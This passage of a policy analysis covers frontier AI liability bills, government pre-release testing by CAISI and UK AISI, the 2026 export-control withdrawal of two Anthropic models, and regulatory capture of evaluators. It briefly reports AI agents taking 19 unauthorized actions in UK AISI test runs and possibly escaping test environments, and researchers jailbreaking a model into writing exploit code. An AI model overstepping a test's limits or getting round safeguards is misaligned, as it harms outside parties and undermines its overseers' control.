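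SB 813 would have based liability protection on private certificates, and the RISE Act would have based it on published documents. Neither bill relied on government testing, and neither passed in 2025. The RISE Act's condition is rather weak because a lab can accurately describe a flaw without fixing it. Disclosure would still help a hospital or law firm decide how much to trust the product.

OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), takes a different position. It would keep labs answerable for severe harms and rejects "blanket safe harbors". It would eventually require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, and require developers to publish the findings and their responses. Publication would increase the risk of findings being used against a lab in court, since anyone considering a lawsuit could read them.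 But a lab that had answered each finding well would also have its defence on record.

The blueprint leaves room for narrower protection. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis that borrows the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't specify the standard of care, who could sue, or whether following the rules would be a safe harbour or only evidence of care. A full safe harbour could end a case early, while evidence of care is only one factor for a jury to weigh. Khan also objects that the blueprint bases accountability on the severity of the harm, when most liability rules are based on conduct. Someone who suffered a serious but not "severe" harm might receive no compensation.

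The blueprint's plan to override state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks" could also shield labs from liability. Khan warns that if Congress doesn't define this phrase precisely, the courts will have to. *Riegel* shows how much could depend on the wording. If a court decided that a negligence suit was a form of state safety regulation, a clause meant to replace state AI statutes could also block injured people's claims. OpenAI's statement about accountability suggests that the company doesn't intend this, but judges would interpret the statute rather than the blueprint.

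Congress has considered narrower pre-emption. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, included a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That wording would probably still allow ordinary negligence claims, because negligence law applies to everyone, but it might block a state law that created special liability for AI developers. The draft also included a voluntary federal programme for testing models.

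American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft relied on public disclosure and licensed private auditors and did not require government approval before release. It therefore lacked the kind of review that protected Medtronic. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good.

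On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors introduced the part of the draft about overseeing frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) covers the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. It would require a developer's safety measures to be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh this risk.

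The July text would also give private verifiers good reason to record every weakness they found. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed proved unsafe, unless the verifier could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. In a later lawsuit, the verifier's reports could become the strongest evidence against a developer that ignored them.

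By autumn the debate had moved further towards holding labs responsible. In September senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were meeting a duty of care by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A government test report could be part of that proof. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that in October Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm done by AI agents. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

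Three broad safety bills were under discussion in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), none of them would override stronger state laws. One, a revised FRONTIER Act, no longer includes binding federal safety standards. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as the system behind *Riegel* does for medical devices. But MONITOR would leave states free to demand more, so a lab could win approval and still face a claim under a tougher state law.

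The SAFE AI Act goes furthest and would require labs to accept both government testing and more liability. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, and Targeted News Service carried their announcement of a full discussion draft on 2 December. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also impose civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

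| Proposal | Condition or duty for the lab | Effect on lawsuits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California (2025 text) | Certificate from a private verifier | Defence against claims for injury and property damage | Not passed in 2025 |
| RISE Act | Publish design information | Protection over errors when professionals use AI | Not passed in 2025 |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI evaluation; publish findings | No blanket safe harbour; overrides some state laws | Company proposal |
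| Great American AI Act | Safety disclosures; private audits | Blocks state laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Private verification | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators in the lab; safety standards | Adds liability for models' unintended actions | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

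None of this gives labs a reason to join voluntary testing now. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced. Most of SAFE AI's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. But a lab that expects more liability in the future might want better test findings today, because a flaw it fixes before release can't injure anyone.

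### Who answers for harm done during a test?

A model can also cause harm before release, while an evaluator is testing it. In 122 test runs in July 2026, AI agents at UK AISI took 19 actions that the testers had not authorized. An unauthorized action can be anything from a trivial shortcut to an attack on someone else's computer, so the count doesn't measure harm. But the runs show that even a well-funded government evaluator can't assume an agent will stay within the limits of a test.

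If an agent leaves a test environment and damages an outside company's systems, the company might blame the evaluator, which chose the task, supplied the tools and controlled the internet connection. It might also blame the lab, which built the model and perhaps removed the safeguards that would have stopped it. If a private contractor had set up the network, as Irregular did in the test of Meta's model, the contractor would be another obvious target.

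The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the British government for the negligence of its staff. An AI agent is not a member of staff, so the company would need to show that a person was careless, for instance by leaving a network open. That would be easier if the evaluator had seen agents misbehave before. After the July runs, UK AISI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen unsanctioned actions.

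Suing the American government is harder. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for the negligence of federal employees, but not for decisions that involve policy judgement or for the negligence of independent contractors. CAISI could argue that deciding how much freedom to give an agent in a national-security test is a policy judgement. If a court agreed, the injured company could sue only the lab or a contractor. A lab that removed safeguards at the government's request could then have to pay damages for a test it did not control.

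The new bills only partly address liability. Under the July FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation would not count as deploying it, so early access would not by itself trigger duties tied to deployment. The text's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities. But the text counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident, with no express exception for tests. These definitions concern the bill's own duties and do not settle who would pay an injured company.

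If SAFE AI's liability for unintended actions applied during government tests, a lab might have to pay for an evaluator's mistake. If it didn't, an outside company harmed in a test could go uncompensated when the government was immune from lawsuits. One solution would be to make the lab pay the victim and let it recover a share from the evaluator, but an American agency would need Congress's permission to promise that money.

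An access agreement can at least reduce disputes by recording who controls the network, who asked for which safeguards to be removed, who can stop a run, and how quickly each side must report an incident. It can also require insurance. For American labs, the agreement's records might even support a defence based on *Boyle*. If officials precisely specified a reduced-safeguard model, and the lab supplied exactly that and disclosed the dangers it knew about, the lab would come much closer to meeting the defence's three conditions than it would with a public release. Courts have disagreed about whether the defence extends beyond military equipment, so a lab could not count on it.

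## What changes when the government can also hold up a release?

A government that can hold up a release can get early access while offering little in return, because labs will cooperate to avoid a loss. The US government showed that it had this power in June 2026, when it forced two Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. Anthropic then promised the government more access, staff and information. But the threat gives labs a reason to cooperate only if cooperating makes such action less likely, and Anthropic had already let the government test its safeguards before the launch.

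### How a threat can replace a gift

Economists worked out the logic of such bargains by studying pollution. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator that asks a firm to cut pollution voluntarily while a legislature may impose a cut by law. The firm compares the cost of the agreement with the law's cost multiplied by its chance of passing. If the law would cost the firm $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing, the firm will accept any voluntary cut that costs it less than $30 million. The regulator can also win the firm's agreement with a subsidy, either alone or combined with the threat of a law.

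How much the firm concedes depends on which side has more bargaining power. The regulator would also rather have a definite agreement than a 30% chance of a law, so a firm with most of the power can offer a small cut in pollution that leaves the regulator only slightly better off than if it waited. If the regulator has most of the power, it can push the firm close to its $30 million limit. Pollution may end up higher or lower than it would have been without the agreement.

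*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) added the public to the model. Citizens have to spend time and money organising before they can win a new law, so firms can clean up just enough that a campaign isn't worth the trouble. American data on toxic chemicals fit this account, since emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. Both sides can gain, because the public gets some improvement without having to campaign. But firms stop cleaning up once the public would no longer campaign, which may be well short of what a law would require.

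The same reasoning applies to the participation condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early access would cost a lab $70 million in delay, leak risk and damage from bad findings, and would bring it $45 million in findings, reputation and legal protection. The lab declines. Now suppose that the government might force the lab's model off the market, at a cost to the lab of $500 million. The lab puts the chance of this at 10% if it refuses testing and at zero if it agrees. Joining then avoids an expected loss of

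> 10% × $500 million = $50 million

which raises the lab's gains to $95 million, so it joins. Any risk of at least 5% would have been enough to close the $25 million gap.

The threat also lets the evaluator offer less. Even if thinner reports from the testers cut the lab's other gains to $20 million, joining would still just cover its costs. The evaluator would keep its access, but flaws that better reports might have revealed would stay in the product.

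All this assumes that joining removes the risk. The table shows what happens if it doesn't, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Other gains | Penalties avoided | Total gains | Costs | Lab's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 45 | 0 | 45 | 70 | Declines |
| Joining cuts the risk from 10% to zero | 45 | 50 | 95 | 70 | Joins |
| The same threat, with poorer findings | 20 | 50 | 70 | 70 | Just joins |
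| Joining cuts the risk from 10% to 6% | 45 | 20 | 65 | 70 | Declines |
| Joining raises the risk from 10% to 12% | 45 | −10 | 35 | 70 | Declines |

Joining could raise the risk if the tests alarmed officials who would otherwise have heard nothing.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

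The administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

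The trigger was a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. Every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

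Officials gave a different account. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders have little to check the government's account against except Anthropic's technical explanation, and the company had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look minor.

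The legal basis was also new. Export controls normally apply to goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies essential to national security and over items that foreign military intelligence services might obtain. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving a copy, was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none.

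One of Anthropic's customers, which has staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. A ruling against the government would weaken the threat to other labs. But a lab that receives such a directive has to obey it or risk prosecution, and winning in court months later would not recover the lost sales.

### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

The Commerce Department eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick's letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic:

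- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
- to report malicious activity to the government

The department may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that the letter gives no criteria for doing so and does not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal.

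Anthropic also added a classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government withdrew a product whose safeguards its own testers rated highly, because of a gap that Anthropic closed in under three weeks.

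Besides the repair, Anthropic said it would give government testers expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, and assign technical staff to work alongside them. It also promised to provide a "significant compute allocation", meaning computing power for the government's tests and research, and to share its threat intelligence reports before publication. A small agency like CAISI could hardly have bought all this. But the threat may not have prompted every offer, since Anthropic described the list as a mixture of new proposals and work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

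### OpenAI's restricted launch

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to release the model only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American lab to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it.

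On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 organisations. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to making the arrangement permanent, because restricted access keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer networks. It said it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This reasoning is close to that in the worked example, since the company accepted a small, certain delay to reduce the chance of a longer one.

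CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had cleared the launch. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The restricted launch probably hurt OpenAI less than the withdrawal hurt Anthropic. Anthropic's models were off the general market for 18 days, and customers had already built products on them. OpenAI's customers had to wait, but they didn't lose a tool they were using. Other labs could reasonably conclude it's better to talk to the government early. But fear of a similar withdrawal can't fully explain OpenAI's behaviour, because the company had started working with officials on the release before the June letter.

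Both companies had given the government access to their models before launch, but OpenAI agreed when officials asked it to limit a release and Anthropic, by the official's account, did not. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a lab avoids the penalty by giving up some control over its release date, and that early access alone may not be enough. The 2024 agreements did not mention this concession.

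### Is this a licensing system?

Five weeks before the export controls, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that labs should voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks to test a model before launch. They considered the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, and two other laws, but doubted that the president could force labs to submit models. Under their proposal, if CAISI found a serious hacking risk, it would alert the cybersecurity agency CISA, which could use an emergency fund to help towns, companies and other vulnerable organisations prepare.

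Ball and Frazier argued that labs would agree to a brief test because it is better than a mandatory regime or a headline blaming them for a cyberattack they could have predicted. The pollution economists described the same bargain. Both sides benefit, since a fixed period limits the delay and the warning reaches people who can act on it. But the argument depends on labs believing that a voluntary system will keep the government from compelling them. Ball and Frazier did not discuss export controls, which the government used in June against a lab that had volunteered.

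By 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball is a senior fellow, was describing the executive order as a de facto system of involuntary licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes a similar charge from the political left. It argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, because the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Adam Conner, who wrote the piece, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. He objects mainly to the secrecy and to one person's control. Officials could, for example, secretly give one political party early access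 to a powerful model and deny it to the other.

Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. In October, Conner (2026) returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal publication Lawfare. He asked which models the unpublished framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

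The administration denies that labs need government permission to release models. A White House official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official added that any testing or meetings were voluntary and that the June order bars mandatory licensing. The official has a point about GPT-5.6 as a formal legal matter, because OpenAI received a request rather than an order. But the claim about the June order is too strong, because the order leaves the government's other powers untouched.

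Kessler's testimony in July further undermines the administration's position. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next lab come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. Labs have more reason to comply with a request when an official who can block their products says this in public.

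The critics are right about the practical effect in June and July, when a lab with a model as capable as Mythos had good reason to think it needed the government's agreement before a general launch. But the arrangement lacks some features of a licence that would help a lab. A licensing law would state what a model has to achieve and let a lab challenge a refusal. Approval might also carry some legal protection, as it did for Medtronic's catheter. OpenAI would struggle to argue in court that the government had approved GPT-5.6, because the White House denies having approved anything.

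Five Democratic senators asked the administration on 3 August what standards it applies, which legal powers it intends to use and how a company can challenge a restriction. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). Labs need the same answers to judge how much protection they get from cooperating. In the worked example, uncertainty could mean that cooperating cuts the risk from 10% to only 6%, rather than to zero, and the lab would decline. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry were yearning for the kind of regulation they had under President Biden, and this confusion may explain why.

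Secrecy can also push labs towards joining. The hightechir newsletter *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* notes that the benchmark for covered models is classified, so a lab can find out whether its model is covered only by talking to the government. It also acknowledges that the framework could instead become irrelevant.

### Open compulsion in Europe and Britain

The European Union sets out its threat to labs in a published law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider. If those don't show whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other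 technical means. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

A provider that refuses access or gives misleading information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Before the Commission decides, the provider can defend itself, and it can then challenge any fine at the EU's Court of Justice. A lab can assess this threat more easily than the one in Lutnick's letters, because it knows the maximum fine and what conduct could lead to it.

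Yet the Act doesn't give the Commission a general right to early access. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission's strongest powers therefore begin at about the time a pre-release evaluator would have finished. European testers who want to examine a model a month before launch will usually still need the lab's permission.

Gaps in definitions can also weaken legal duties. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU. But according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act defines a serious incident only for AI *systems*, which are products built around a model, and not for the models themselves. A lab that wanted to disclose little could argue that an event involving only its model did not qualify.

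The British government has no comparable power, although it promised in 2024 to put UK AISI on a statutory footing. A useful law would have to settle much that the British memoranda leave out. It would need to specify which models it covers, when a lab must notify the institute, how long testers get, whether they can demand a version of the model with reduced safeguards, and what happens to a lab that refuses.

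Most of the labs are American, which weakens any British threat to hold up a release. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a lab might respond by launching there a few weeks late, and British users would lose more than the lab would. A legal duty to allow testing could also conflict with what another government asks of a lab. In September, the US government reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from UK AISI, which they could do without breaking any British law. Under a compulsory scheme, they would have had to disobey one government or delay their British launches. That would give Britain some leverage, but a lab would take a serious risk by defying the US government, which had switched off Fable and Mythos.

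### What an evaluator with legal powers still needs

A legal order can make a lab hand over things that exist and that the evaluator knows to ask for. Much of the value of the 2025 tests came from help such as OpenAI's weekly meetings with UK AISI and the range of specially prepared models that Anthropic supplied. An evaluator could write a demand for each of these afterwards, but it would have struggled to describe them in advance.

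Timing also depends on the lab's goodwill. Only the lab knows when a model in training suddenly becomes good at hacking. A law can require notice, but an uncooperative lab could wait until the last permitted day and then send thousands of pages. It could also supply a carelessly prepared reduced-safeguard model that performs badly. The testers might then wrongly conclude that the model lacked an ability, and they would struggle to prove that the lab was at fault.

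Willing help from the lab's staff may be the most important thing that an order can't fully secure. An engineer who wants the test to succeed will tell the testers that they have set up a tool wrongly, or that an odd score probably comes from a bug. An engineer under legal compulsion is more likely to answer only the question asked and involve a lawyer. Pressure can also produce such help, at least when the lab wants a quick result, as OpenAI showed by keeping its experts in Washington during CAISI's tests. The lab has less reason to help once the model is on sale.

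Compulsion still gives an evaluator access to labs that wouldn't grant it voluntarily. It also protects cooperative labs from falling behind rivals that skip the tests. An evaluator could reasonably run most tests by agreement and use legal power only when a lab refuses. But that works only if labs keep telling the evaluator about problems when the government could use the same information to stop a launch.

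### Do threats make companies more candid?

The best evidence comes from American pollution control. Under the Audit Policy of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a company that finds a violation through its own checks can avoid much of the fine. It must normally report the violation within 21 days and correct it within 60. It also has to come forward before the government would have found the problem anyway.

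*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined which industrial facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. They were also more likely to do so where the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed.

A second study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), examined whether plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 kept their promises to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were the least reliable. Regular inspection seems to have supported honest effort, while companies under direct threat tended to make promises to escape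 trouble.

Toffel and Short reached a more hopeful result in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011). Facilities that reported their own violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so regulators were justified in inspecting them less. However, the reports may have left out the worst problems. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that companies mostly used the Audit Policy to disclose minor violations, such as faulty record-keeping.

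A calculation with invented numbers shows why leniency matters so much. Suppose that a lab discovers a jailbreak in a model it has already released. If officials learn of it, there is a 50% chance that they will force a withdrawal costing $500 million. If the lab stays silent, there is a 20% chance that they will find out anyway. The lab compares

> reporting: 50% × $500 million = $250 million
>
> silence: 20% × 50% × $500 million = $50 million

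and says nothing. A bigger threat doesn't help. If a withdrawal would cost $1 billion, both figures double and silence is still five times cheaper. Better detection narrows the gap, but even if officials were certain to find out, the lab would gain nothing by confessing first. If the government instead withdrew only 5% of the models whose makers reported a flaw themselves, reporting would cost the lab $25 million in expectation, and it would come forward.

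Candour is harder to get from AI labs than from polluters. Environmental rules specify what counts as a violation, and an inspector can sample the air without the company's help. CAISI has no agreed list of forbidden jailbreaks, and it can examine the inside of a model only as far as the lab allows. Outsiders can find some flaws in a released model, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable. They are much less likely to discover that an unreleased model behaved alarmingly in a lab's private tests, which is what a government would most want to know before a launch.

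On this evidence, the June settlement is poorly designed to encourage candour. Anthropic promised to report malicious activity while its products were under export control, and Short and Toffel found that companies are less likely to keep promises of this kind. Anthropic has other reasons to keep this one, since it already publishes threat reports and had called for government power to block unsafe releases. But while the EPA tells companies in advance how much leniency a prompt report will earn, Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls. Anthropic can't know whether a flaw it reports itself will be treated more leniently than the one Amazon reported.

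## Does the exchange make evaluators serve the labs they test?

Nothing on the public record shows that CAISI or UK AISI has changed a finding to please a lab. The conditions for regulatory capture exist, because both evaluators need the labs' goodwill, recruit from the same small group of experts as the labs, and belong to departments that also promote the AI industry. But the best-documented interference with either evaluator has come from politicians.

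### How an industry captures its overseer

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries seek regulation because it can protect them. A few firms gain a lot from a favourable rule and will offer politicians votes and campaign money to get it, while each member of the public loses too little to fight back. Stigler gave the example of the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

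Applied to AI, the theory predicts that big labs will ask for tests that smaller rivals can't afford. Voluntary testing does little to keep rivals out, since a new company can release its model without it, but a compulsory licence could be much more effective.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, explained capture by hidden information. In their model, a legislature can't see a firm's true costs and relies on an agency to discover them. If the agency reports that costs are low, the legislature cuts the firm's profits. The agency can't invent evidence, but it can claim to have found nothing, and the firm will reward it for doing so. Let *G* be the firm's gain from silence, and *k* the benefit that reaches the official from each dollar the firm spends on favours. The official will report honestly if the reward for reporting, *r*, is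 large enough:

> *r* ≥ *k* × *G*

Suppose a lab would lose $200 million if a finding came out, and so would spend up to that much on favours to keep it quiet. Hinting at a future job is an inefficient way to pay someone, so assume each dollar of favours is worth only 5 cents to the official. For the official to report the finding anyway, reporting must be worth at least $10 million to them, counting professional pride and the fear of getting caught.

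A government can raise *r* by rewarding discoveries, lower *k* by restricting gifts and jobs, or lower *G* by making less depend on each report. New powers over labs may therefore backfire, because a lab has far more reason to want a bad finding suppressed once it can lead to a product being taken off the market.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains a form of capture that needs no payment, which the legal scholar James Kwak described in 2013. Officials are more likely to adopt the views of people who belong to their own group, move in their social circles or have higher status. Evaluators and lab researchers often have the same training and attend the same conferences, so a lab's view of which risks matter may seem like common sense to evaluators. Shared culture could also make evaluators tougher, because many people who study the dangers of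 AI distrust the companies racing to build it.

Capture is easy to allege, so Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). An accuser has to:

- state what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could overturn
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
- show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have caused much of it

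They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulator, from weak capture, which only reduces the good the regulator does. An evaluator that finds real flaws but describes them too gently would be weakly captured.

### Evidence from banks, drugs and aircraft

A federal agency and a state agency take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how lenient each agency is with the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks failed more often in states where the gap between the two was wider.

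The study found no sign that state examiners were seeking jobs at banks. To some extent they had fewer resources, and they seemed to give more weight to the local economy. An evaluator inside a department that wants AI companies to thrive could likewise become lenient out of concern for the industry, even if no official sought a personal reward.

The "revolving door", the movement of staff between regulators and industry, may also influence regulators less than is usually assumed. *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, a 1992 study of Australian nursing-home inspectors by Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite, measured how far inspectors identified with the industry, sympathised with its problems and lacked toughness. It found that these were separate traits, and that inspectors' past jobs in the industry, or hopes of future ones, had only weak effects on them.

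In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of thousands of American bank regulators through their published CVs. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense than when it was weak, the opposite of what we would expect if they earned jobs by going easy on banks. The pattern fits the explanation that banks pay for people who understand strict rules. That is reassuring about leniency, but it would give officials a reason to favour complicated rules that only they can explain.

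The closest parallel to the exchange between labs and evaluators comes from medicine. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return has aimed to review most applications by fixed deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

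The FDA replied that the researchers had misclassified some drugs, and that the link was not statistically significant in the agency's corrected data. In a larger study in 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems after last-minute approvals. Even so, the pattern is weak evidence of capture, because patients with AIDS and cancer had also demanded faster decisions. It is better evidence that deadlines make reviewers hurry, and the 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409 could do the same to evaluators, whatever they think of the lab.

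The Boeing 737 MAX case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA lets a manufacturer's employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the respondents who did this work said they had felt undue pressure.

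Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. That was fraud more than capture, since the FAA couldn't act on information it didn't have. Better evidence of capture is a House committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. The FAA relied too heavily on Boeing even though it had legal powers over the company that no British or American evaluator has over a lab.

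### Dependence on the next model

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about AI policy with experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts in 15 interviews pointed to agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others. Lobbying and similar advocacy came up in 13, and companies' control over information in nine. Most of the experts nevertheless thought that American AI policy had not been captured. They worried mainly that companies would secure weak rules or none, and only three discussed Stigler's concern about rules that keep out competitors.

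The interviews took place before the first American testing agreements, so they can't show whether labs have captured CAISI. But labs could plausibly set the agenda of any evaluator that designs its tests with them. The evaluator may end up looking hardest for the dangers that labs already accept as their responsibility.

A need for future access can silence even an evaluator that cares only about the public. Suppose that each early test does 10 units of good and that a lab releases four models a year. Publishing a harsh finding would do another 15 units of good, but there is a 25% chance that the lab would respond by refusing access for two years. The expected loss is

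> 25% × 8 tests × 10 units = 20 units

so the evaluator keeps quiet. It would publish if the chance of losing access were below about 19%.

Carpenter and Moss's standard could miss this kind of influence, because a lab that never threatens to leave still benefits from the evaluator's caution, and no document would prove intent. But a lab that left would lose test findings and some of its credibility. In the United States it might also expose itself to export controls, so the threat to leave is now less believable there than in Britain.

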